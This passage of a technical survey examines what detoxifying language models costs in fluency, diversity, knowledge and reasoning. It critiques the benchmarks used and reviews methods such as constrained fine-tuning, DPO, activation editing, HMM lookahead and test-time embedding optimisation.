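
Detoxification can make a model's text less fluent, less varied or less relevant to the prompt, and it can make the model lose knowledge or reason less well. Papers often group some of these properties as "quality", although a method can improve one and damage another.

### Measuring each kind of loss

| Loss | Usual measure | What can mislead it |
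|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Perplexity of the output under another model | One phrase repeated many times |
| Diversity | Share of distinct words or word sequences | Random words |
| Relevance | Similarity to the prompt or to a reference text | Copying the prompt |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | A model that picks good answers but writes badly |
| Reasoning | Accuracy on problems with several steps | A correct answer in an unexpected format |

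Repetitive text can have very low perplexity. If a four-token phrase repeats to fill a 32-token continuation, and the scoring model gives each token a probability of 10% the first time and 95% after that, the perplexity is 1.4, far lower than that of ordinary prose. A milder form of this happens in real tests. When *Detoxification for LLM* applied the UniDetox method to GPT2-XL, the perplexity of the output fell from 17.5 to 11.3, which looks like better writing, but the share of distinct word pairs also fell, from 0.43 to 0.33. In LLaMA2-7B, perplexity improved slightly while that share dropped from 0.41 to 0.22.

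Perplexity also depends on how the model samples. Untreated GPT-2 Large scored 11.3 in the Quark experiments but 4.1 in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. The prompts differed, but the main reason is probably the latter's sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose the most likely word nearly every time. Other fluency scores barely vary between systems. *Text Detoxification* (2025) compared systems that rewrite toxic sentences and found that all of them scored at least about as high on fluency as human writers, while several of the strongest detoxifiers changed the meaning.

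Incoherent text can score well on diversity measures, since a string of random words consists almost entirely of distinct pairs. Random words would also score very well on the measure that *Projecting Out the Malice* calls "fluency", which is the entropy of the generated text. Training on a varied corpus doesn't guarantee varied output. The rewritten hate speech in *Detoxification for LLM* had a slightly higher share of distinct word pairs than the original text (0.389 against 0.380), yet the share in GPT2-XL's output fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after training on the rewritten text. The paper suggests that strong detoxification makes outputs more cautious and formulaic.

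To measure relevance, *Projecting Out the Malice* compares the model's text with a Wikipedia article on the same subject, using word counts that give rare words more weight. This detects when a model changes the subject, but "the king killed the bishop" and "the bishop killed the king" get the same score because word order doesn't affect the counts.

The usual test of knowledge is MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Scoring normally compares the probabilities of the options, so the model never has to write a sentence, and the test can miss losses that appear when it does. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), raising the strength of alignment from 0 to 2 lowered the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B by only 2.1 points, from 71.4% to 69.3%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working, fell from 82.2% to 65.5%.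 The paper describes the overall loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 17 points. Some of that drop could come from answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise, but finding out how much would require checking the outputs.

### Trade-off curves

Most methods have a strength setting, such as the weight $\lambda$ of a penalty. A trade-off curve plots toxicity against one measure of utility as that setting changes. The settings that no other setting beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. One method is clearly better than another only if its frontier has better utility at the toxicity levels of interest.

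Take an imaginary model that starts with 23% toxic outputs and 75.5% accuracy, and two methods at three strengths each:

| Toxic outputs | Accuracy, method A | Accuracy, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| 13% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| 10% | 71.0% | 69.0% |

Method A is better at every level of toxicity. But a paper that tested A only at its strongest setting and B only at its weakest would report accuracies of 71.0% and 73.5%, and B would appear to preserve more of the model. B would still look better if the loss in accuracy were divided by the reduction in toxicity, since A loses 0.35 points per point of toxicity removed and B loses 0.29. Accuracy falls faster as toxicity gets lower, much as the minimum KL divergence rises faster, so a method tested at its strongest setting looks less efficient.

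*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* compares its own method with another, RAD, on GPT-2 Large. At a strength of 50, RAD had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.209, against 0.156 for the paper's method. At a strength of 100, RAD had the lower toxicity, at 0.134, but its perplexity had risen from 5.5 to 7.2. Toxicity runs from 0 to 1 and perplexity has no upper limit, so there is no natural way to convert one into the other. When the trade-off curves of two methods cross, the choice between them depends on how much toxicity the developer will accept.

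Drawing the curves takes many training runs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the frontiers of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but most detoxification papers report one setting per method.

### Different penalties for toxic and general text

Meng and colleagues wanted to train on general text as well as toxic text, because they expected training on a small toxicity dataset alone to make the model forget other things. Their auxiliary model, however, had learned only from ToxiGen samples and gave poor guidance on anything else. Their adaptive regulariser therefore chooses the penalty by the source of each text:

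$$L = -\sum_{D} \ln p_\theta(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{D_T} D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) + \lambda \sum_{D \setminus D_T} D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $D$ is all the training text, $D_T$ is the toxicity-related part and $p_0$ is the original model. The penalty pulls the model towards $q$, the estimate of the compliant distribution, on toxicity-related text and back towards $p_0$ on general text. "Adaptive" refers only to this choice of target, since $\lambda$ stays fixed during training. With more than two sources, each could have its own oracle and target.

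With the penalty at $\lambda = 10$, the value Meng and colleagues used, the model learns little from general text, and training on it mostly keeps the model close to the original. Suppose the original model continues a phrase with "Paris" 60% of the time, while the training corpus does so 80% of the time. Imitation alone would move the model to 80%. With the penalty, the loss is smallest at 70% for $\lambda = 1$ and at 62% for $\lambda = 10$.

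The change removes a penalty on general text that relied on poor estimates of the satisfaction probability, and it adds an anchor to the original model. Without the anchor, the model would gradually drift on harmless text even if those estimates were perfect, because each round's target starts from the current model, not the original. Testing a version with no penalty on general text would have shown how much each part contributes.

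### The utility experiment

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B and Falcon-7B on equal parts of ToxiGen and WikiText. They measured the percentage of toxic continuations of ToxiGen prompts, accuracy on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, and average accuracy with no examples in the prompt on four tests of commonsense reasoning and reading. Filtering means ordinary fine-tuning after removing all text that the ToxiGen classifier labelled toxic.

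| Method | Llama: toxic | MMLU | Common sense | Falcon: toxic | MMLU | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 76.1 |
| Filtering | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 | 13.6 | 26.4 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 | 9.8 | 25.4 | 74.4 |
| Decoding control | 16.8 | 31.1 | 71.4 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 72.5 |
| New method, not adaptive | 13.6 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 7.1 | 24.1 | 71.8 |
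| New method, adaptive | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 | 7.3 | 26.1 | 74.5 |

Every method lowered both utility scores. The new method's adaptive regulariser was clearly worthwhile. On Llama, it recovered 3.5 of the 4.7 points lost on MMLU and 1.7 of the 3.7 lost on common sense, while raising toxicity by 0.6 points. The results for Falcon were similar.

The paper also claims the best trade-off of all the methods, but the evidence for this is weaker. On Llama, the adaptive version beat reinforcement learning by 1.0 point on toxicity, 0.3 on MMLU and 0.4 on common sense. With 5,000 prompts, the toxicity difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and 0.3 points on MMLU is about 42 of roughly 14,000 questions. The paper again doesn't report variation between training runs, which could easily be larger than these margins.

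The Falcon results are better evidence on toxicity. The new method beat reinforcement learning by 2.5 points, more than four standard errors of sampling noise, and their common sense scores were practically equal. But Falcon's MMLU scores barely measure knowledge. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the untreated model, at 27.2%, could lose only about two points before reaching chance, and two of the treated models scored below chance.

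The paper's trade-off curve plots toxicity against common sense for the new method on Llama as $\lambda$ varies. The table reports the other methods at only one setting each. Reinforcement learning also has settings that control its strength, including the number of updates and the weight of a KL penalty, and a different choice might have put it on the other side of the curve.

The comparison also applies the adaptive term, a penalty for departing from the original model on WikiText, only to the new method. Without this penalty, the new method was less toxic than reinforcement learning on Llama but scored 3.2 points lower on MMLU and 1.3 lower on common sense, so neither was better overall. The new method did better on all three measures only with the penalty. The penalty is not specific to constrained fine-tuning, and a developer could add it to reinforcement learning in the same way. Until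 someone does, the experiment is stronger evidence for the penalty than for the constraint method.

### Pairwise comparisons by OPT-30B

Meng and colleagues also used a larger language model, OPT-30B, to choose between two systems' continuations of ToxiGen prompts. The adaptive version won 51.4% of comparisons against untreated Llama, 61.3% against reinforcement learning and 61.6% against filtering.

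The paper does not report how many comparisons OPT-30B made. A 51.4% win rate would be two standard errors above an even split only with about 5,000 comparisons, so it is best treated as a tie, as the paper mostly does. The 61.3% figure is more robust because it would be about two standard errors above an even split with as few as 100 comparisons.

It is harder to establish why the judge chose the continuations it did. OPT-30B is an ordinary pretrained model from 2022 that was not trained as a judge, and the paper doesn't give the instruction it received. Such a model might favour familiar wording, longer text, whichever continuation came first, or non-toxic text. Suppose it always chose the non-toxic continuation when only one of the two was toxic, and that toxicity in the two systems was independent. Given the toxicity rates in the table, an overall win rate of 51.4% would then mean winning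 only 46% of the remaining pairs, so the lower toxicity could conceal a small loss of quality. This matters less for the comparison with reinforcement learning, because those two systems had nearly equal toxicity.

All the comparisons used ToxiGen prompts, many of them hostile statements about minority groups, so the win rates don't show how the model writes on other subjects. It also isn't clear what a good continuation of a hostile statement is, since the most relevant one may well be more abuse. A better test would use ordinary prompts, swap the order of the two texts, and check a sample of the verdicts against human raters. It would also rate fluency and toxicity separately, as the rating guide in *CausalDetox* (2026) does, because toxic text can be fluent and clean text can be clumsy.

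### The constraint, the estimates or the training text?

Utility can fall because the constraint rules out useful outputs, in which case a developer would relax the constraint or improve the oracle. It can also fall because the auxiliary model poorly estimates the probability that an output will satisfy the constraint, and the developer would then train that model on more varied text. If utility falls because training on a narrow corpus makes the language model forget what it learned earlier, the developer would change the training data.

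Four comparisons with the untreated model would separate these causes:

| Compared with the untreated model | Constraint | Estimation errors | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling from the original model | Yes | No | No |
| Decoding control with the auxiliary model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on the same text without a penalty | No | No | Yes |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

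Rejection sampling enforces the oracle exactly and changes no weights, so any loss it causes must come from the constraint. On a benchmark question, it could lower the score only by discarding answers that the toxicity classifier rejects. The classifier is unlikely to reject a date or the letter C, and the least-cost formula also predicts almost no change on prompts whose outputs nearly all pass. The constraint is therefore the least likely explanation for lower MMLU scores, but Meng and colleagues did not test this by running rejection sampling on MMLU.

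Their other results suggest that the estimates are responsible for the losses. Decoding control doesn't change the language model's weights, so it can't cause forgetting, yet it lowered Llama's scores by 4.0 points on MMLU and 4.2 on common sense. Filtering, the closest method in the table to fine-tuning without a penalty, lowered each score by only 0.5 points. Falcon's common sense score fell by 3.6 points with decoding control and 1.2 with filtering.

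Small errors in the auxiliary model can change an answer. Suppose Llama gives option A a probability of 0.40 and option B 0.38, though neither relates to toxicity. An auxiliary model trained only on statements about minority groups might estimate a satisfaction probability of 0.90 after "A" and 0.96 after "B". The weighted values are then 0.360 for A and 0.365 for B, so the answer changes to B.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the filtered corpus lacked the texts that the ToxiGen classifier had labelled toxic, and training on the full corpus might have caused more forgetting. Filtering also lost to the untreated model in 55.7% of pairwise comparisons, although the two had almost the same toxicity, which suggests that the training text damaged something the benchmarks didn't detect. Reinforcement learning used no auxiliary model and still lost 1.5 points on MMLU and 2.4 on common sense,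 so estimation errors can't explain every loss in the table.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of how much a model forgets was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task. Weight changes and several other candidates were worse predictors. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in language models.

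Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further on the digits alone. They counted any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. Many distributions over labels satisfy this rule perfectly. The researchers calculated the one closest to the original network's distribution and trained on labels drawn from it. The network retained more of its ability to recognise clothing than after reinforcement learning, and much more than after training on an arbitrary set of correct labels.

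That target is the same kind of distribution as $q^*$, so the result supports choosing the nearest compliant distribution. However, the result comes from a toy problem where the target is known exactly. Shenfeld and colleagues also put the original model first in the divergence, which makes it infinite when a constraint forbids outputs the original could produce. Their law may therefore overstate the harm from a complete ban.

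In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to eight billion parameters. They traced it to on-policy data, meaning text the model being trained has just written. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference. Supervised training on correct answers from the initial model still caused considerable forgetting, but generating fresh answers at the start of every epoch reduced it substantially.

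They explain this with a simulation in which one peak of a distribution stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. Minimising the divergence with the target first, as supervised training does, drew probability away from the old peak and reduced its overlap with the target by 0.12. With the model first, the new peak moved into place and the old one barely changed. When the starting distribution had only one peak, putting the model first caused slightly more forgetting, but Chen and colleagues consider several peaks more realistic for language models. Meng and colleagues' penalty also puts the model first.

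WikiText is therefore an odd choice for the general half of the corpus, because people wrote it, not the model, and the anchor has to undo part of what the imitation term does. Meng and colleagues already sample from the current model in every round, so they could also have sampled harmless text and trained on that. The model would probably forget less, but nobody has tested this in their method. Chen and colleagues removed a KL penalty from training that was already on-policy, whereas the anchor acts on outside text, where drift is more likely, so their findings don't show that the anchor is useless.

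### Costs in newer models

Results from 2025 and 2026 don't show that the cost has shrunk. The fine-tuning in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) lowered MMLU scores by 2.3 points for LLaMA2-7B and 4.2 for Falcon-7B, averaged over five runs. Meng and colleagues reported losses of 1.2 points for Llama-7B and 1.1 for Falcon-7B. These losses aren't directly comparable. The newer method also removed more toxicity, and the two papers must have run MMLU differently, since untreated Falcon-7B scored 39.3% in one and 27.2% in the other. Both papers detoxified only models from 2023 or earlier.

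The loss varies widely among newer models. The same alignment lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score by 17 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 2.3, and Llama's MMLU score didn't fall. Both models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, rose by several points.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can lose more task performance. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three of them for five epochs on 1,000 examples to refuse harmful requests, an aim related to detoxification but not identical to it. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each request with a short fixed thought and a refusal. Training on it lowered s1.1-32B's share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but also lowered its average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from 63.4% to 32.5%. The underlying model had scored higher, at 40.8%, before any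 reasoning training.

The other dataset, SafeChain, contains long chains of thought. The table shows its effect on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on harmful answers:

| Model | GPQA before | After | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 30.5% |

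LIMO-32B lost eight points of accuracy and became no safer, so a gain in safety can't explain the loss. The DeepSeek model lost only one point, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain data. Both cases fit the finding that training on text unlike the model's own causes forgetting, but they aren't conclusive. LIMO-32B's loss amounts to 16 of 198 questions, and the DeepSeek model also gained less safety than s1.1-32B did.

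*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "inevitably" causes, but whether the loss is inevitable is disputed. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to avoid the loss, such as distilling safety data from reasoning models and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning.

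Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to eliminate it. They train on safety and reasoning tasks together and compare the gradients of the two losses, $g_s$ and $g_r$. If the gradients conflict, which means that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

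With $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the corrected gradient is $(0, 0.8)$. The safety update keeps 80% of its length and no longer opposes the reasoning gradient. To keep more of the safety gradient, the method also favours reasoning examples that conflict with it least. Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, without loss of general reasoning.

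The guarantee is narrower than the claim because it holds only for small steps and only for abilities that the reasoning data cover. A model could still lose its knowledge of history while it trains on mathematics and code. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the fall in reasoning performance from its level before safety training, but the training also teaches reasoning directly, so a gain from the extra mathematics could cancel a loss from the safety data. A fairer baseline is a model that gets the same reasoning training but no safety training. They use that baseline to derive the correction for a single step, and making the same comparison over a whole training run would show whether the tax is zero.

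## What changes inside the model, and control without retraining

A model can score low for toxicity because it can't write abuse, or because it can but seldom does. A model that can't write abuse can't write a bully's dialogue for a novel. Some low-scoring models may not even be able to tell abuse from ordinary text, which would make them useless for moderating comments. A model that can write abuse but seldom does keeps both uses, but it can also still insult a user. The constraint only limits how often outputs fail, so it doesn't distinguish between these models.

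Classification tests directly measure whether a model can recognize toxic text. It is harder to show that a model can't generate such text, because clean outputs show only that the tested prompts rarely produce it. Researchers have therefore also examined the models' internals.

### Learning to recognise toxicity without writing it

A model can avoid toxic language without recognising it, for example by giving the same polite reply to every prompt, so Meng and colleagues are not strictly right to argue that avoidance requires recognition. Recognition is still useful in itself, but the obvious way to teach it is to train on labelled toxic comments, which may also teach the model to write them.

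They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-7B on Jigsaw, formatted as questions and answers. In ordinary language-model training, the model learned to imitate the whole text. The constrained version added the toxicity penalty, using an auxiliary model trained on Perspective's labels for RealToxicityPrompts samples. Another version computed the loss on the answers alone. The classification score is the AUC (area under the ROC curve).

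| Training on Jigsaw | Average Perspective score | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.910 |
| Whole text | 0.344 | 0.966 |
| Whole text, with the constraint | 0.288 | 0.959 |
| Answers alone | 0.314 | 0.972 |

Ordinary training improved recognition but made the model's own text more toxic. The constraint reversed the rise in toxicity and kept nearly all of the improvement in recognition. Toxicity fell from 0.315 to 0.288, about half the reduction the method achieved in the first Llama experiment. The smaller reduction is unsurprising because the rest of the loss trains the model to imitate toxic comments.

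Training on the answers alone also avoided the rise in toxicity, without a constraint, an auxiliary model or an oracle, and it produced the best classifier. The model receives each comment as input but isn't trained to reproduce it. The conflict between recognising and writing toxicity therefore comes from imitating the comments. Meng and colleagues treat this version as an upper bound on classification, but it is also the simplest choice for a developer who only wants a classifier. The constraint is more useful when a developer needs to train on toxic text itself or wants toxicity to fall below its starting level. Combining the constraint with answer-only training might have both lowered toxicity and kept the best classification, but the experiment didn't include that combination.

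The untreated model already scored 0.910, so Llama had learned to recognise much of this toxicity during pretraining. A pretraining corpus without abuse might leave a model worse at recognising it, but an experiment that starts from a pretrained model can't test this. A good classification score also doesn't show that a model uses this ability when it writes. Meng and colleagues warn that training on a toxic corpus may teach a model to produce toxic content it couldn't produce before, even if it produces less toxicity overall.

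### What DPO changes inside GPT-2

Two studies have examined how preference training with DPO reduces toxicity. Both concentrate on the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. A transformer keeps a running vector $x$ for each token, and each layer adds something to it. The contribution of an MLP layer is a sum over thousands of neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

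Here $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function. The key $k_i$ determines which contexts activate the neuron, and the value vector $v_i$ determines which words become more likely when it is active. Newer models compute the activation $m_i$ differently, but the sum has the same form.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on GPT-2 Medium to find the direction in the model's internal space that best separates toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They selected the 128 value vectors closest to this direction. The words these vectors promote include swearwords, insults and sexual terms. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, so the direction influences what the model writes.

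DPO cut the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Each parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before DPO. The toxic value vectors were still in place but were less active, because small changes in earlier layers added up to an offset in $x$ that kept it away from the region where the toxic neurons activate.

Suppose a toxic neuron activates when one coordinate of $x$ is above zero, and a hostile prompt brings that coordinate to 0.5. If 1,000 earlier neurons each lower it by 0.001, the coordinate ends at −0.5 and the toxic neuron stays almost inactive, even though its key and value vectors have not changed.

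After DPO, GPT-2 can still write abuse but seldom does. The ability remains in the weights, so the suppression can be reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes are small and widely spread because training discourages departures from the original model. Meng and colleagues' method also aims to stay close to the original model, by seeking the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraints. It may therefore leave the same ability in place, but nobody in these studies looked inside a model trained that way.

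### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether lower activations in toxic neurons are enough to explain the drop in toxicity after DPO. They ran the original model but set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO, a technique called activation patching. If those neurons explained the whole drop, patching them would reduce toxicity as much as DPO does. The scores below come from Detoxify, on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. The last column is for the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe.

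| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the fall from 256 toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

A narrower definition, which counts only neurons that promote recognisably toxic words, gives shares from 0.4% to 19.7%. The toxic neurons still contribute disproportionately for their number. In GPT-2 Medium, the 256 neurons are 0.26% of all MLP neurons but account for nearly a quarter of the effect.

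Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to slight shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. The shift reduced the neuron's contribution to the toxic direction in 52% to 58% of them and increased it in the others. Toxicity fell because the reductions outweighed the increases. A neuron can contribute to the reduction by becoming less active if its value vector points in the toxic direction, or more active if the vector points the opposite way. Activations can also start out positive or negative, which gives four groups of neurons.

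In Llama-3.1-8B, patching one group reproduced 3% of DPO's reduction, two groups 12%, three groups 41% and all four 85%. The groups are almost equal in size, so their effects are evidently not additive. Each group's measured contribution depends on the order of patching, and a small effect from patching the toxic neurons alone doesn't prove that DPO could work without them. A complementary test would restore only those neurons to their original activations in the DPO-trained model.

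Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. This is not very surprising, because the patch includes all the neurons whose shifts moved the model away from the toxic direction and none of those that moved it toward that direction.

### Editing activations

If DPO works through many small shifts in activation, a developer could make similar shifts directly and leave the weights alone. Yang and colleagues edit each selected neuron as follows, where $w$ is the direction of the toxicity probe:

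$$m_i' = m_i - \alpha\, |m_i|\, \text{sign}(v_i \cdot w)$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, an activation of 2.00 falls to 1.98 in a neuron that points in the toxic direction and rises to 2.02 in one that points the opposite way. Each change is only 1%, but the method makes it in more than 200,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B at once. The table gives the results for that model. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations.

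| Method | Toxicity | Log perplexity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.496 | 1.94 | 7.0 | 0.225 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 2.69 | 14.7 | 0.221 |
| Editing 55% of neurons | 0.241 | 1.96 | 7.1 | 0.196 |
| Editing 80% of neurons | 0.045 | 2.19 | 8.9 | 0.186 |

DPO doubled perplexity, though this is easy to miss because the paper reports perplexity as a logarithm. Editing reached the same toxicity and left perplexity nearly unchanged, but it lowered the F1 score by 13%, compared with 2% for DPO. The two measures can give different results because perplexity depends on how well the model predicts existing text, while F1 depends on what it writes. The claim that editing outperforms DPO therefore holds only for toxicity and perplexity. The table also has just one DPO setting per model, and a gentler one might have raised perplexity less.

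Yang and colleagues also tried editing without a trained probe. As the toxic direction, they used the difference between the average embeddings of five toxic words and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "thanks". Editing 60% of Llama's neurons this way gave a toxicity of 0.258, a perplexity of 9.8 and an F1 of 0.210, a reasonable result for ten words of data. Editing 80% raised perplexity to 337, so the share of neurons to edit must be chosen more carefully with this cruder direction than with a trained probe.

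Both versions assume that toxicity lies along a single direction. Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium and found that the same neuron could promote toxicity along one and oppose it along another. The probe's direction is also closest to swearwords in most of the models, so edits based on it may do little to reduce politely worded contempt. *CausalDetox* applies the general idea to attention heads selected by their causal effect.

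### Looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

Control at generation time can also adjust token probabilities by applying the token rule for $q^*$ directly. The auxiliary model of Meng and colleagues can estimate the satisfaction probability, but it has to learn to do so from samples, separately for each attribute.

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, calculate the estimate instead. They first train a hidden Markov model (HMM) to imitate the language model. An HMM assumes that each word depends only on a hidden state, and that each state depends only on the one before. They also restrict the toxicity classifier to a product of word weights between 0 and 1, so an insult might have a weight of 0.1 and "table" a weight of 1. If $\bar w(z')$ is the average weight of the words that state $z'$ produces, the expected score of the words still to come after state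 $z$ is

$$E_t(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z)\, \bar w(z')\, E_{t+1}(z')$$

The calculation starts at the end of the text, where $E$ is 1, and works backwards. Imagine an HMM with only two states, calm and heated. Words from the calm state have an average weight of 1, and words from the heated state 0.7. Calm text stays calm 90% of the time, and heated text stays heated 80% of the time. The expected scores are then:

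| Words left | From the calm state | From the heated state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A harmless word that leads into the heated state therefore loses probability before any insult appears. The calculation covers every possible continuation, and the work grows linearly with the length of the text. Controlling a new attribute requires only new word weights. Weng and colleagues fitted weights for 76 fictional and historical characters in about three seconds each, using roughly 300 examples per character.

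The calculation is exact for the HMM, but the HMM only roughly approximates the language model. A product of word weights also ignores word order and context, so "only an idiot would say that you are wrong" scores as badly as a direct insult made from the same words. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers match the oracle better.

Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, improved the HMM's use of context. An ordinary HMM made almost the same next-word predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" as it did when "employee" replaced "coach". Their version uses the language model's internal state to estimate the HMM's current hidden state, then looks ahead with the HMM as before.

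The table shows results for GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity rate | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary HMM | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |
| HMM with the model's internal state | 0.152 | 1.5% | 29.8 | 0.85 |

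Yidou-Weng and colleagues' full results table shows that the toxicity rate fell from 0.254 to 0.015 and maximum toxicity fell from 0.385 to 0.152. Their text describes the first drop as one in average toxicity in one place and in maximum toxicity in another. The gain over the ordinary HMM is small.

Both papers also list results for PPO, Quark and other methods, but most of these come from earlier publications and evidently aren't on the same scale as the new results, perhaps because Perspective had changed in the meantime. For example, the tables give GPT-2 an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 untreated and 0.428 after extra pretraining on clean text, whereas the original comparison found that this pretraining lowered it from 0.527 to 0.428. Weng and colleagues trained the DPO model themselves, so the comparison with DPO is more reliable.

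HMM lookahead produced less toxic text than DPO and preserved much more variety. Weng and colleagues argue that DPO's low perplexity is a sign of repetitive text, and the drop in distinct word pairs under DPO supports this. But in their test on Gemma-2B, a GPT-4 judge rated DPO's fluency at 3.94, above both the untreated model (3.76) and the HMM method (3.72), so some of DPO's apparent fluency may be real.

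Lookahead works best when the constraint is an exact rule. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested it on CommonGen, where the output must include certain words. A simple automaton can track which words are still missing, and the HMM method satisfied the constraint every time on both the development and test sets. The neurally-decomposed oracle reached 88.8% on the development set. A toxicity constraint has no such guarantee, because no automaton can decide whether a sentence is abusive.

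### Sampling temperature and test-time optimisation

Whether reweighting works at all can depend on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a token that would normally be twice as likely as another becomes 1,024 times as likely, so doubling or tripling the other token's final probability has almost no effect. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* compares several methods at this temperature on the most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The model is again GPT-2 Large, with three continuations per prompt.

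| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| Self-disciplined sampling (SASA) | 0.579 | 62.1% | 4.2 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| RAD, strength 75 | 0.159 | 6.6% | 6.3 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.7 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.5 |

SASA (Ko et al., 2025) uses the model's own representations to separate toxic from non-toxic text and adjusts token probabilities accordingly. In this test it barely reduced toxicity at any of three strengths, which the paper attributes to the low temperature. The result is therefore weak evidence about SASA at ordinary temperatures, where Ko et al. reported much larger gains. DExperts, which combines the model's probabilities with those of two smaller models, also had little effect. RAD, which guides generation with a reward model, and DeStein, which edits activations, remained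 effective but raised perplexity more.

TIDE, the paper's own method, changes neither the weights nor the token probabilities. It adjusts the embeddings of the prompt, the vectors that represent its tokens, in a loop:

1. The model writes a continuation, and Perspective scores it.
2. The method adds random noise to the embeddings, several times over, and scores the continuation from each noisy copy.
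3. It averages the noise patterns, weighted by how much each one raised the score, which estimates the direction of increasing toxicity.
4. It moves the embeddings a short way in the opposite direction, without letting them stray too far from the original.
5. It stops once the score is below 0.5.

GPT-2 needed 3.17 rounds on average. The adjusted embeddings still decoded to the original prompt, so its text did not change.

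The toxicity rate of 0.3% is weaker evidence than it appears, because TIDE's loop runs until the output scores below the test's threshold on the same scorer used for the final evaluation. TIDE also had lower toxicity than its rivals at similar perplexity when Detoxify did the final scoring instead, which is better evidence. The comparison doesn't include rejection sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, TIDE generates 17 continuations in every round, and a developer with the same compute could sample 17 ordinary continuations at a higher temperature and keep a nontoxic one.

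### Running cost, access and persistence

Fine-tuning costs a lot once and then nothing extra per reply, while the cost of the alternatives grows with use:

| Approach | Preparation | Time per reply | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A training run for each new attribute | Unchanged | Weights, during training |
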